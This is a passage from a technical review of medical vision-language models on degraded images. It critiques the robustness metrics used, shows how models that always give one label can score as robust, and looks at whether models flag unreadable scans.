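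MedGemma's specificity, the share of normal photographs it called normal, fell by 77.5%. Some of the model's errors may have been sensible responses, because answering that a photograph is too poor to read counts as wrong.

### Multiple-choice questions at two severity levels

Liu and colleagues tested a much larger group, with 9 commercial models, 21 open general-purpose ones and 10 built for medicine. Each model received an image and a multiple-choice question and had to reply with a single letter. The researchers ran every test three times and counted a reply without a letter as wrong.

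They describe a "severe accuracy collapse" in their abstract and, elsewhere, a "catastrophic collapse" beyond a certain level of degradation. In a later paper, *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) repeat the claim, writing that accuracy on this benchmark "collapses" as degradation increases.

The averages do not support that wording. Accuracy falls by a mean of 3.0 points across the six groups of clinical skills, taking together L1 and L2, the milder and more severe of the radiologists' two levels. The mean drop across the five categories of degradation is 3.6 points. The figures differ because the first weights each skill group equally and the second weights each category equally.

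At L1, models lost 1.2 points on average, though GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the 14-billion-parameter version of the medical model Hulu-Med improved slightly. At L2, the average loss was 5.8 points. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost the most, 8.6 points, but still answered 52.5% of the questions correctly. A loss of that size should concern a hospital, but it is too small to call a collapse.

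One reason to think that the averages understate the damage is that models can get answers right by guessing. If every question had four options and a model guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, an accuracy of 61.5% would mean that it knew about 49% of the answers, and 55.7% would mean that it knew about 41%. In relative terms, its knowledge would have fallen by about 16%, compared with 9% for its accuracy.

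The other is that accuracy is a net figure. If a model answers 615 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean images and 557 at L2, it may have lost 58 correct answers and gained none, or lost 158 and gained 100. The second model would be much less dependable, but the two would have the same score. (Some answers would change anyway, because the researchers used a setting that makes the models' replies partly random.)

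#### The claimed cliff

Liu and colleagues also describe a "cliff effect", in which models tolerate mild degradation and then fail abruptly. Accuracy does fall faster at the higher level, dropping by an average of 1.2 points from clean images to L1 and 4.6 points from L1 to L2.

Three levels are too few to establish a sudden drop in accuracy, though. The radiologists chose L1 and L2 for their clinical meaning, so the second step may be a larger change in the image than the first. A smooth decline could also produce similar numbers. If L2 were twice as strong as L1 and the loss grew with the square of the strength, a loss of 1.2 points at L1 would become 4.8 at L2, close to the actual 5.8. Distinguishing a sudden drop from a smooth decline would take several more levels. Testing radiologists on the same questions would show whether their accuracy also falls faster near L2.

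#### Which degradations did most harm

| Category | What it mostly contains | Average drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artefacts | CT with missing angles, MRI scanning faults | 5.4 |
| Motion | rotation of the image | 4.6 |
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 3.2 |
| Resolution and blur | low resolution, motion blur | 3.0 |
| Intensity | brightness, exposure, contrast | 2.0 |

About 91% of the pairs in the "motion" category contain a rotated image, while motion blur is in the resolution category. Rotation destroys almost no information, so the 4.6-point loss on motion suggests that the models depend on seeing anatomy in its usual orientation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.0 points on motion but only 0.9 on intensity changes.

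The artefact category includes only CT, MRI and pathology images, more than half of them CT, so comparing it with the other categories is partly a comparison of imaging types. The result is still informative because the radiologists set the thresholds for each corruption separately. When images are about equally readable to a doctor, models seem to lose more accuracy from scanner artefacts than from a change in brightness. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on everyday pictures, which do not contain such artefacts. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models trained on different data.

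At L2, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points for commercial models, 5.8 for open general-purpose models and 5.8 for medical models, which gives little support to the idea that medical training helps. The medical models probably learned from mostly good scans, though, and might do better if their training included poor ones.

#### Which skills suffered most

Average accuracy fell most on anatomical recognition (naming the structure in an image), by 4.5 points. It fell by 3.4 points on clinical understanding (almost entirely disease diagnosis), 3.2 on basic science, 2.7 on imaging perception (mostly counting) and 2.2 on diagnostic reasoning.

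Treatment planning lost less than 2 points, but the researchers' description of it as the most resilient skill is misleading. With degraded images, the models averaged 19.8% on treatment questions, about what guessing among five options would give, and several open models scored close to zero. Models that can't answer the questions even with clean images have almost no accuracy to lose. The treatment result is also based on only 148 pairs, probably built from fewer than 35 original questions. Disease diagnosis accounts for 12,908 pairs, or 63% of the degraded set, so the overall scores mostly reflect diagnosis.

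GPT-5 is a better test of whether degraded images reduce accuracy on treatment questions, because it could answer those questions. It scored 78.8% with degraded images, 2.3 points below its score with clean images. The loss may be small because the question's text contains much of the information needed to answer it.

### Answering, locating and captioning

Cui and colleagues tested two general-purpose models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three medical models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5) on three tasks, using 500 samples. How far accuracy fell on degraded images depended heavily on the task.

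In VQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, and lost 36.1 points. Every other model lost less than 8 points, including GPT-4o mini, which lost about 6, and MedGemma, which lost 3.1. An accuracy score based on 500 answers has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the differences among the small drops may mean little, but chance cannot explain a drop of 36. The cause is unclear, though refusals and badly formatted replies might account for part of the loss, because the scoring counts anything except the right option as an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 5.4 points at L2 in the study by Liu and colleagues, so the 36-point drop may not be a fixed property of the model.

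The breakdown by corruption is also hard to reconcile with that number. Cui and colleagues report that motion blur and Gaussian blur caused the largest drops in VQA, about 8 points each. But Gemini, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma lost about 45 points in total, which averages to about 9 points per model across all five even if the other two lost nothing. The largest drops cannot be smaller than the average drop, so the 8-point figures presumably cover different models or severity levels. They may still show which corruptions are worse.

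#### Visual grounding

Accuracy fell the most on grounding. MedGemma placed 65.4% of its boxes correctly on clean images and 22.3% on degraded ones, while MedGemma 1.5 went from 69.2% to 29.0%. JPEG-style compression artefacts and Gaussian noise caused the largest drops, at 32.9 and 32.6 points. Neither moves anything in the image, so the correct box stays the same.

The scoring rule probably makes the losses look more sudden than they are. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5, and anything less counts as a complete failure. If a predicted box is the same size as the true box but displaced horizontally by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is (1 − d)/(1 + d). A 25% displacement gives 0.60, which passes, and 34% gives 0.49, which fails. For a lesion 60 pixels wide, the difference between those two displacements is about 5 pixels. Some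 failed boxes might therefore still point a radiologist to the right area, while others might be on the wrong side of the body. The average IoU before and after degradation would help to separate these cases.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the task itself. The medical models needed extra training to do grounding at all, so the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They did not fine-tune any model for VQA or captioning. They conclude that fine-tuning improves performance but reduces robustness. However, precise localisation may simply be more easily disrupted by image degradation, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-4o mini and Gemini had no such training, but they placed at most 10% of the boxes correctly even on clean images, so their results cannot separate the explanations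 either.

#### Captioning

Image degradation seemed to have little effect on caption quality. Cui and colleagues scored captions with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1, and every model's score fell by less than 0.02, even at high severity. They suggest that captions depend on an image's general content, which low-level corruptions leave mostly intact.

BLEU may also fail to detect the harm. It measures how many of a caption's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference caption, with a penalty for captions that are too short. Suppose the reference is "chest X-ray shows a large left pleural effusion with no pneumothorax", and a model writes "right" instead of "left". Ten of its 11 words match, as do 8 of its 10 two-word sequences, 6 of its 9 three-word sequences and 4 of its 8 four-word sequences. The usual formula multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, giving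 0.70. This is a high score, even though the error could lead a clinician to insert a needle into the wrong side of the chest.

A correct paraphrase can score much lower. "Large left-sided pleural effusion on chest radiograph without pneumothorax" has the same meaning as the reference but shares no three-word sequence with it, so it scores zero under the basic formula.

Suppose a model's captions match their references perfectly on clean images, and noise makes it name the wrong side in 5 captions out of 100. The average BLEU would fall by 5% of 0.30, or 0.015. A drop of less than 0.02 is therefore compatible with a serious error in one caption out of 20. Real captions start with much lower scores, so an error can lower the average even less.

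The stable BLEU scores are weak evidence that captions remain medically correct. Mehmood and colleagues warn that report generation is especially prone to invented findings and omissions, and that benchmark scores alone do not establish clinical usefulness. Better tests would be to use a score based on findings, such as RadGraph F1, or to ask radiologists to read captions of clean and degraded versions of the same image.

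### Which patterns recur

Noise lowered average accuracy in all three studies. It was the most damaging corruption for X-ray diagnosis in the tests by Cheng and colleagues and one of the two worst for grounding. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, it did less harm than scanner artefacts or rotation. BiomedCLIP's higher accuracy on noisy MRI shows that the effect also depends on the imaging type.

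Blur was the worst corruption for VQA in one study and did moderate harm in another. Cheng and colleagues simulated motion but did not test blur separately. Blur also harms models without a language component. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, which tested a conventional image classifier on X-rays of a small wrist bone, lists Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise among the three most influential changes. Part of the weakness probably comes from how neural networks process images, so a better language model might not remove it.

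Changes in overall brightness seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues place them in the mildest category, and *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) provides some indirect support. In that study, 16 open models rated the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, and brightness changes lowered them by only 0.8%. However, a lower quality rating is the right response to a pixelated image and does not mean that the model would misdiagnose it.

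Precise localisation looks fragile, but there is less evidence for this than for the effect of noise. Only the grounding test on LoRA-tuned models measures it directly. Among the skills Liu and colleagues tested, anatomical recognition had the largest drop, and they suggest that tasks needing finer visual detail suffer more. This is indirect evidence, because naming an organ is a different task from drawing a box around a lesion.

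Cheng and colleagues found that intensity artefacts did more harm than spatial ones, whereas Liu and colleagues found that intensity changes were the mildest category. These results differ mostly because the two studies define intensity differently. Cheng and colleagues count noise, motion and the bias field as intensity artefacts, while Liu and colleagues use the term for brightness, exposure and contrast. The studies agree on rotation, which lowered accuracy for all three imaging types in the earlier study as well.

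Medical models were not consistently more robust than general-purpose models. They were more stable than Gemini in VQA and about as robust as general-purpose models in the test of 40, but they had two of the largest drops that Cheng and colleagues report. Brain MRI may be a relatively easy case. It had the smallest loss in that study, and Cui and colleagues also found it the most stable when they tested segmentation models, which outline structures and do not produce text. Neither result is much evidence about MRI of other parts of the body.

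### How old the tested models are

None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and no accuracy results on degraded medical images appear to have been published for any such model. The commercial models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from June to October 2024. The newest models in the larger comparison by Liu and colleagues, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from late 2025. Cui and colleagues tested MedGemma 1.5, which came out in January 2026.

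More recent papers have not filled this gap. In an October 2026 preprint, Hao and Floresca applied noise and blur in small steps, but they used MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and the open general-purpose model Ovis. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.4, but its visual changes reorder the images without changing their quality.

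The one comparison across several model generations shows no trend toward smaller accuracy losses on degraded images, though newer models may well score higher on clean ones. On the same questions, accuracy at L2 fell by 7.3 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for GPT-4.1, 6.0 for GPT-5 and 6.4 for GPT-5.1.

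## Can a model score as robust by ignoring the image?

A model that gives the same answer whatever the image can score as robust, because degradation cannot lower its accuracy and its absolute and relative drops are therefore both zero. In at least one published set of results, some models seem to behave this way, and one of them got the best robustness score on one dataset.

Imam and colleagues tested five contrastive models on their own benchmark, MediMeta-C, and on the older MedMNIST-C. The models were CLIP, three existing medical models (MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP), and RobustMedCLIP, which the researchers made by fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on a small share of clean images. Each accuracy on corrupted images is an average over five severity levels.

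UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on 326 clean mammograms, each either malignant or benign. Its score was the same under Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness changes, contrast changes and pixelation. On BreastMNIST, a set of 156 breast images, it scored 73.08% both on clean images and under all seven corruptions.

The simplest explanation is that UniMedCLIP gave every image in a set the same label. Its score would then be the share of images with that label, which is 129 of the 326 mammograms and 114 of the 156 BreastMNIST images. If so, giving every mammogram the other label would score 60.43%, just below the 60.64% average of RobustMedCLIP, the most accurate model on corrupted mammograms.

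The chest X-rays in MediMeta-C show a similar pattern. CLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP all scored 37.50% (234 out of 624) on the clean images. Three separately trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly unless they all gave nearly every X-ray the same label.

Corruption can also make a working model give almost every image the same answer. On the chest X-rays in *MedMNIST-C*, where the choice was between normal and pneumonia, RobustMedCLIP's accuracy fell from 87.02% to 37.79% under impulse noise. Random guessing would score about 50%, and always giving the rarer label would score 37.50%, so the model was probably giving almost every noisy X-ray the same label. Once that happens, more noise cannot lower its accuracy much further.

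### Mean corruption error

Imam and colleagues measured robustness mainly by mean corruption error (mCE), which they adapted from ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs. It compares a model's errors on corrupted images with those of a reference model, in this case CLIP. If E(s, c) is the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy, at severity level s of corruption c, then:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for CLIP

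mCE = the average of CE(c) over all the corruptions

The results are percentages, and lower is better. CLIP scores 100 by definition, and a model with an mCE of 50 makes roughly half as many errors as CLIP. Dividing the two average error rates gives the same CE as dividing the sums, because both sums cover five levels.

For example, the models had to sort pictures of blood cells into eight types. Under Gaussian noise, RobustMedCLIP averaged 32.30% accuracy and CLIP 17.58%. RobustMedCLIP's corruption error is therefore (100 − 32.30) / (100 − 17.58) = 67.70 / 82.42, or 82.1%. Averaging this with its corruption errors for the other six corruptions gives an mCE of 70.1.

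The full results for blood cells in MediMeta-C show how far mCE can diverge from the drop in accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop (points) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 17.8% | 18.4% | −0.6 | 100.0 |
| MedCLIP | 13.8% | 12.8% | 0.9 | 106.9 |
| BiomedCLIP | 8.6% | 8.3% | 0.3 | 112.4 |
| UniMedCLIP | 11.6% | 14.7% | −3.1 | 104.5 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 80.1% | 42.7% | 37.3 | 70.1 |

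RobustMedCLIP has the best mCE but by far the largest drop in accuracy. Corruption cut its accuracy by nearly half and almost tripled its error rate. CLIP's accuracy did not drop, but it was wrong about four cells out of five even on clean images. Random guessing among the eight cell types would score 12.5%, so none of the four existing models had much accuracy to lose.

The drop measures how much worse a model performs on corrupted images than on clean ones, so a model that performs poorly on both can have a small drop. The mCE measures how often a model is wrong on corrupted images compared with CLIP. A model can score well on it despite a large drop if its accuracy on clean images is high enough. For someone choosing a model to use on poor images, mCE is more useful, but an mCE of 70 does not mean that the model withstands corruption. Under impulse noise, RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on blood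 cells was 19.06%, barely better than CLIP's.

mCE also does not reliably reveal when a model gives every image the same label. On BreastMNIST, UniMedCLIP did this and still had the best mCE of the five models, at 64.7, ahead of BiomedCLIP at 67.6 and RobustMedCLIP at 78.7. Its label happened to be correct for most of the images, while CLIP's accuracy averaged only 56.1% under corruption. On the mammograms, UniMedCLIP again used a single label, but that label was correct for only a minority of the images, and the model's mCE of 104.7 was the worst of the five.

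A model that always gave the more common label for the mammograms would have an mCE of about 68.6, calculated with CLIP's published accuracies as the reference. RobustMedCLIP had the best score, at 68.2.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. This version does measure the drop in accuracy, but it needs a reference model that gets worse under corruption. On blood cells, CLIP's accuracy hardly changed under Gaussian noise and rose slightly under brightness changes. With CLIP as the reference, the denominator would be close to zero for noise and negative for brightness, so the result would be meaningless.

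### What happened with the fundus photographs

BiomedCLIP had the highest mCE in the study, 372.3, on MediMeta-C's fundus photographs, which the models had to label normal or abnormal. But corruption did not lower its overall accuracy, which was 20.94% on clean photographs and averaged 21.04% on corrupted ones.

| Model | Clean | Contrast changes | Impulse noise | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
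| CLIP | 78.28% | 78.81% | 78.94% | 100.0 |
| MedCLIP | 54.06% | 65.81% | 23.38% | 226.6 |
| BiomedCLIP | 20.94% | 21.59% | 20.94% | 372.3 |
| UniMedCLIP | 78.91% | 79.03% | 79.06% | 100.3 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 79.38% | 72.34% | 46.59% | 134.1 |

BiomedCLIP's accuracy of 20.94% is 134 of the 640 photographs, and UniMedCLIP's 79.06% under impulse noise is 506. These counts add up to 640, presumably because BiomedCLIP gave nearly every photograph the rarer label and UniMedCLIP gave nearly every one the more common label. If so, BiomedCLIP's mCE of 372 mostly reflects which label it usually gave. A rule that always gave the more common label would have an mCE of about 98.7, better than any of the five models.

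Imam and colleagues describe all the models as relatively resilient on fundus photographs and suggest that anatomical context offsets the distortion. A simpler explanation for CLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP is that they give nearly the same answer for every image. MedCLIP and RobustMedCLIP both lost more than 30 points under impulse noise, so "relatively resilient" does not describe them.

The accuracy table doesn't support the publicity about fundus photography. MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), a news article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, called fundus photography "a horror story" in which some models "collapsed under a simple contrast tweak". In the table, the largest loss from contrast changes was RobustMedCLIP's 7 points, and MedCLIP improved by almost 12. On the fundus photographs in *MedMNIST-C*, the largest loss was 3 points. The averages could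 hide a collapse at the highest severity level, and the table leaves out the versions built on ResNet, an older type of image encoder. Contrast changes did serious damage on blood cells, where they lowered RobustMedCLIP's accuracy from 80.05% to 47.98%.

The article also reports that baseline models "suffered more than a two-fold increase in error on average", but average error more than doubled in only one of the 40 combinations of four existing models and ten datasets, MedCLIP on the *MedMNIST-C* chest X-rays. On MediMeta-C, the four models' mean accuracy was 36.3% on both clean and corrupted images. The claim may come from misreading mCE scores above 200, which mean that a model made more than twice as many errors as CLIP, not more than twice as many as it made on clean images.

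The study also makes the more careful claim that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness, but its tables give this less support than one might expect. On eight of the ten datasets, the most accurate model on clean images still ranked first under corruption. On the other two, fundus photographs and BreastMNIST, RobustMedCLIP lost its lead to a model that seems to have given nearly every image the same label.

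### Rare anatomy in unaltered images

Few models give the same answer to every question, but more may give whichever answer is usually true and rely too little on the image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for this on rare anatomy, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. It calls these cases natural adversarial anatomy, after an existing term for ordinary photographs that are easy for people and hard for models. Unlike in an adversarial attack, nobody has altered the images to mislead the model.

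The test has 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. Its 34 simple questions ask about things like how many fingers are visible or which side the tip of the heart is on. The correct answer always differs between the rare and typical versions. A model that always answered "five fingers" would get every typical hand right and every hand with an extra finger wrong.

Mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91.2% and 83.0%, so the rare images were not much harder for people with some training. GPT-5 did best on the rare images, but still fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, and it got no rare image right on 16 of the 34 questions. (The abstract gives drops of 39–51% for the three best models. Those are relative drops, and the absolute ones are 26 to 41 points.)

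Most of the mistakes were what a person would guess without looking at the image. The models answered that there were two kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one, and that there were five fingers in 74% of cases where a hand had extra fingers.

Making the model bigger did not help. Accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 25.9% for the 235-billion-parameter version. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of the eight models given this hint. When the prompt wrongly suggested rare anatomy, models began to fail on images of typical anatomy.

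Most medical datasets show mostly typical anatomy, so a model can keep its score on degraded images by answering with what is typical. For example, if noise hides the fingers in an X-ray of an ordinary hand, "five" is still correct even if the model can't count them. Mayer and colleagues found that the performance gap between typical and rare anatomy persisted when they degraded the images.

The results do not show that these models ignore images completely. A model that always gave the usual answer would have scored zero on the rare images, and the average score was 28%. Part of the problem may be that the image encoder barely captures what is unusual in the image. The researchers found that encoder features for rare and typical images of the same body part were hard to tell apart, though their method averaged over the whole image and could have diluted a small detail.

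The default answer also depends on the question. In a small follow-up, the researchers asked three models to make clinical decisions that depended on the anatomy. This time they did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy, apparently because they favoured the cautious option, which was right for the rare cases. Their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignores the image.

### Reordering the slices or the labels

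A model can also be unstable when nothing relevant in the image has changed. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* tested four models on brain MRI slices from 90 patients. Half the patients had glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere in the body. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models had to name the type of tumour or answer that they were unsure.

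The researchers then reversed or shuffled the order of the slices, or swapped the order of the two diseases in the prompt. None of this changes the correct answer. The table gives the share of patients for whom each model's answer changed on T2 scans, which highlight fluid and swelling.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Changed: slices reversed | Changed: slices shuffled | Changed: disease names swapped |
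| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 47.8% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 67.8% |

A model that picked one of the three possible answers at random each time would change its answer for 66.7% of patients. Swapping two names in the prompt therefore changed MedGemma's diagnoses about as often as random choice would. On contrast-enhanced T1 scans, where MedGemma was more accurate, the swap still changed 59.1% of its answers.

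However, a low rate of changes, like a small drop in accuracy, does not show that a model uses the image. A model that answered "glioblastoma" for every patient would have a rate of zero and an accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.4 had some of the lowest rates in the table, but its accuracy was only 52.2%, or about 57% excluding the patients for whom it was unsure.

The researchers also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. With no tumour visible in the contrast-enhanced scans, MedGemma still named a type of tumour for 76.1% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%.

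### Controls that expose the problem

The simplest control is a majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. It needs no model, and on the fundus photographs it would have shown that 79% accuracy was unimpressive. If the test set has equal numbers of normal and diseased images, as Cheng and colleagues' did, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, which makes the problem easy to spot.

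Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does the same job on an uneven test set. A model that always answers "diseased" has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the mix of patients.

Another control replaces each image with a blank one. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) did this with 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, each chosen because it required the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9%, but three other models' accuracy fell by only 2.4% to 8.5%.

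Shuffling the images among the questions is a similar control, except that the model still receives a real scan. *MedProb* (2026) compares both controls using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. With every image black, probes on two general-purpose models reached 67% to 68% on the standard datasets SLAKE and VQA-RAD. With mismatched images, they reached 66% to 69%, 6 to 18 points below their accuracy with the right images. These results show how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone, although the predictions come from the probes and are not the models' own answers.

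*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes two more variants. One cuts the image into 32 × 32 pixel patches and rearranges them, which keeps the local texture but destroys the anatomy. The other substitutes an image that looks similar but has a different correct answer.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) showed that tests with blank or noise images can mislead. They asked eight systems, including two that received only the text, 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise, the three vision-language models that did use the image answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding. Accuracy in such a test equals the share of questions whose correct answer is No, so the same model could score 75% on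 one dataset and 25% on another even though it uses X-rays the same way.

Their main test instead swaps in another patient's X-ray and keeps the question the same. The new patient has the same label for the finding in one version and the opposite label in the other. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its correct answers often in the opposite-label version and rarely in the same-label version. The difference between the two rates equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the new X-rays, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

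Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model on this measure, changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label reversed and about 22% when it did not. So it used the image, but it kept nearly half of its originally correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% and 14% in the same two cases, so its answers barely depended on the label.

LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question it answered. On the questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was therefore 59.7%, but its balanced accuracy was 50.0%. On a set of 80 X-rays of varying difficulty, all of which showed the finding, it scored 100%, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

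Cui and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Med on VQA, and it lost less than 8 points on degraded images. The loss may be small partly because the model tends to give the same answer regardless of the image. It's hard to be sure, because the model's behaviour depends on the prompt. When Lotfinia and colleagues used a shorter version of the question, LLaVA-Med mostly returned empty replies, and the few answers it gave were all "No".

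Covering the finding is a less decisive test than swapping the X-ray, because the rest of the image often contains enough evidence to support a diagnosis. On X-rays that showed the finding, Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers when a black rectangle covered the region a radiologist had marked. Two radiologists who read X-rays altered in the same way changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers.

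Researchers could add most of these controls to existing corruption benchmarks with little extra work. If the benchmarks reported balanced accuracy at each severity level, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP would both score about 50% on the fundus photographs, instead of 21% and 79%. The swap could also use degraded images. A model that copes with blur should still change its answer when a blurred X-ray of healthy lungs replaces a blurred X-ray of pneumonia.

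## Do models notice when an image is too poor to read?

If an image is too degraded for anyone to read, any diagnosis is a guess. A model should instead report that the image is unreadable, so that somebody can repeat the scan.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models flag poor image quality, using the strong versions of their five artefacts. They read every answer and sorted it into one of four classes: normal, diseased, poor image quality, or refusal, which included advice to consult a specialist. The detection rate is the share of all answers in the poor-quality class. Flagging poor quality counts as right on a strongly degraded image but wrong on a weakly degraded one. Advice to see a specialist counts as a failure on both, though it might protect the patient about as well as flagging poor quality does.

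A detection rate also means little without the rate of false flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unreadable, and a model flags 78% of those and 20% of the readable ones. It would flag 39 unreadable images and 190 readable ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Cheng and colleagues don't report a false-flag rate, but they published their labels for all the answers, so it should be possible to calculate one.

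### Detection of strong artefacts

On average, the models flagged 19.4% of the strongly degraded brain MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the chest X-rays. The researchers left out BiomedCLIP, which can only choose among the labels it receives, and Llama 3.2, which called most images diseased. The individual results vary much more than the averages suggest:

| Images | Strong artefact | Model | Flagged |
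| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain MRI | noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 94.5% |
| Brain MRI | motion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 82.5% |
| Brain MRI | motion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 62.9% |
| Brain MRI | motion | GPT-4o | 23.0% |
| Brain MRI | rotation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0% |
| OCT | bias field | MedGemma | 69.0% |
| OCT | bias field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 47.1% |
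| Fundus photographs | real, ungradable | MedGemma | 78.0% |

The June version of Claude flagged nearly every noisy brain scan and none of the rotated ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models recognise the statistical pattern of Gaussian noise, but this is a guess, since the model's training data is secret. The difference may also arise because people often describe grainy pictures as poor in quality but rarely say that of sideways ones.

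The rotation result may not be a failure, because "poor image quality" would be an odd description of a scan that is only turned. This also affects the averages. A model that flagged every image with noise, motion or a bias field, but none of the rotated or cropped ones, would average only 60% over the five artefacts.

A model should probably mention when a scan is the wrong way up, especially if the question is about left and right. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on the checks that come before a diagnosis, such as whether the image shows the right body part in a plausible orientation. The models were unreliable, and several reported anomalies in normal images. Their accuracy also differed considerably between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

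MedGemma's 78.0% on fundus photographs is the most encouraging result in the table, because those images came from hospitals and were really ungradable. MedGemma may have scored well partly because it tends to flag any photograph that looks bad, which could also explain why its specificity fell on photographs that were poor but readable.

### What the prompt allows

The October version of Claude flagged 62.9% of brain scans with strong noise when it could answer freely. When the prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal", it flagged 5.1%. (The article gives the same 62.9%, with the same confidence interval, for this model on motion, so one of the two may be a copying error. Even so, the gap between prompts is very large.)

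A model given the restrictive prompt can flag an image only by disobeying its instructions, so the 5.1% is a poor measure of whether the model can recognise noise. It is still a reason for concern about deployment. Cheng and colleagues suggest using label-only prompts for fast community screening, where many images may be processed without a doctor looking at each one. Such a system would need an "unreadable" label.

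The overall averages may include the label-only prompt, in which case they understate what the models can do when allowed to answer freely. For example, a model with the two rates above would average 34% across the two prompts.

Asking the model to describe the image first can also help. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma 4B on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. When it had to answer directly, the model diagnosed 88% of them, usually as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the image before deciding, it abstained on 72%. However, a higher abstention rate is only an improvement if the model still answers when the lesion is visible, and step-by-step prompts led GPT-4o to refuse more chest X-rays that were still readable.

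### Reasoning that contradicts the conclusion

A free-text answer also shows whether a model's explanation agrees with its verdict. Of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, only MedGemma produced the contradictions mentioned earlier, on 20.4% of clean chest X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion artefacts. The rate rose as the artefacts got stronger, and noise, motion and the bias field caused more contradictions than rotation and cropping. The researchers suspect that the model's small size is the cause, but they did not compare it with a larger version.

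These conflicts make the accuracy scores harder to interpret. There were only two possible diagnoses, so if the reasoning supports one and the conclusion is the other, exactly one is right. Scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion could change MedGemma's accuracy on the motion images by as much as 42.7 points in either direction.

A conflict is easy to spot but would be an unreliable warning of a poor image. A hospital that relied on it would flag one in five clean X-rays and miss more than half of the X-rays with motion.

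### Direct questions about image quality

Cheng and colleagues asked about disease, so a model had to bring up image quality unprompted. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) introduced MedQ-Bench, a benchmark that tests models directly on image quality. It covers five imaging types and more than 40 kinds of degradation. The 23 models tested were clearly worse than human experts, especially at detecting mild degradation and comparing similar images. Several medical models did worse than general-purpose ones.

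Training seems to help. *MedQ-Engine* (2026) reports 78.2% accuracy on questions of this type for a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model. Non-experts scored 62.5%, and random guessing would score 37.9%. The trained model beat much larger models, including commercial ones, so model size doesn't appear to be the main obstacle.

These results concern a separate skill from diagnosis. A model may answer correctly that a scan is noisy and then, in another conversation, diagnose the same scan without mentioning the noise. (Using a quality check as a safeguard before diagnosis is a matter for later.)

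### An explicit option to abstain

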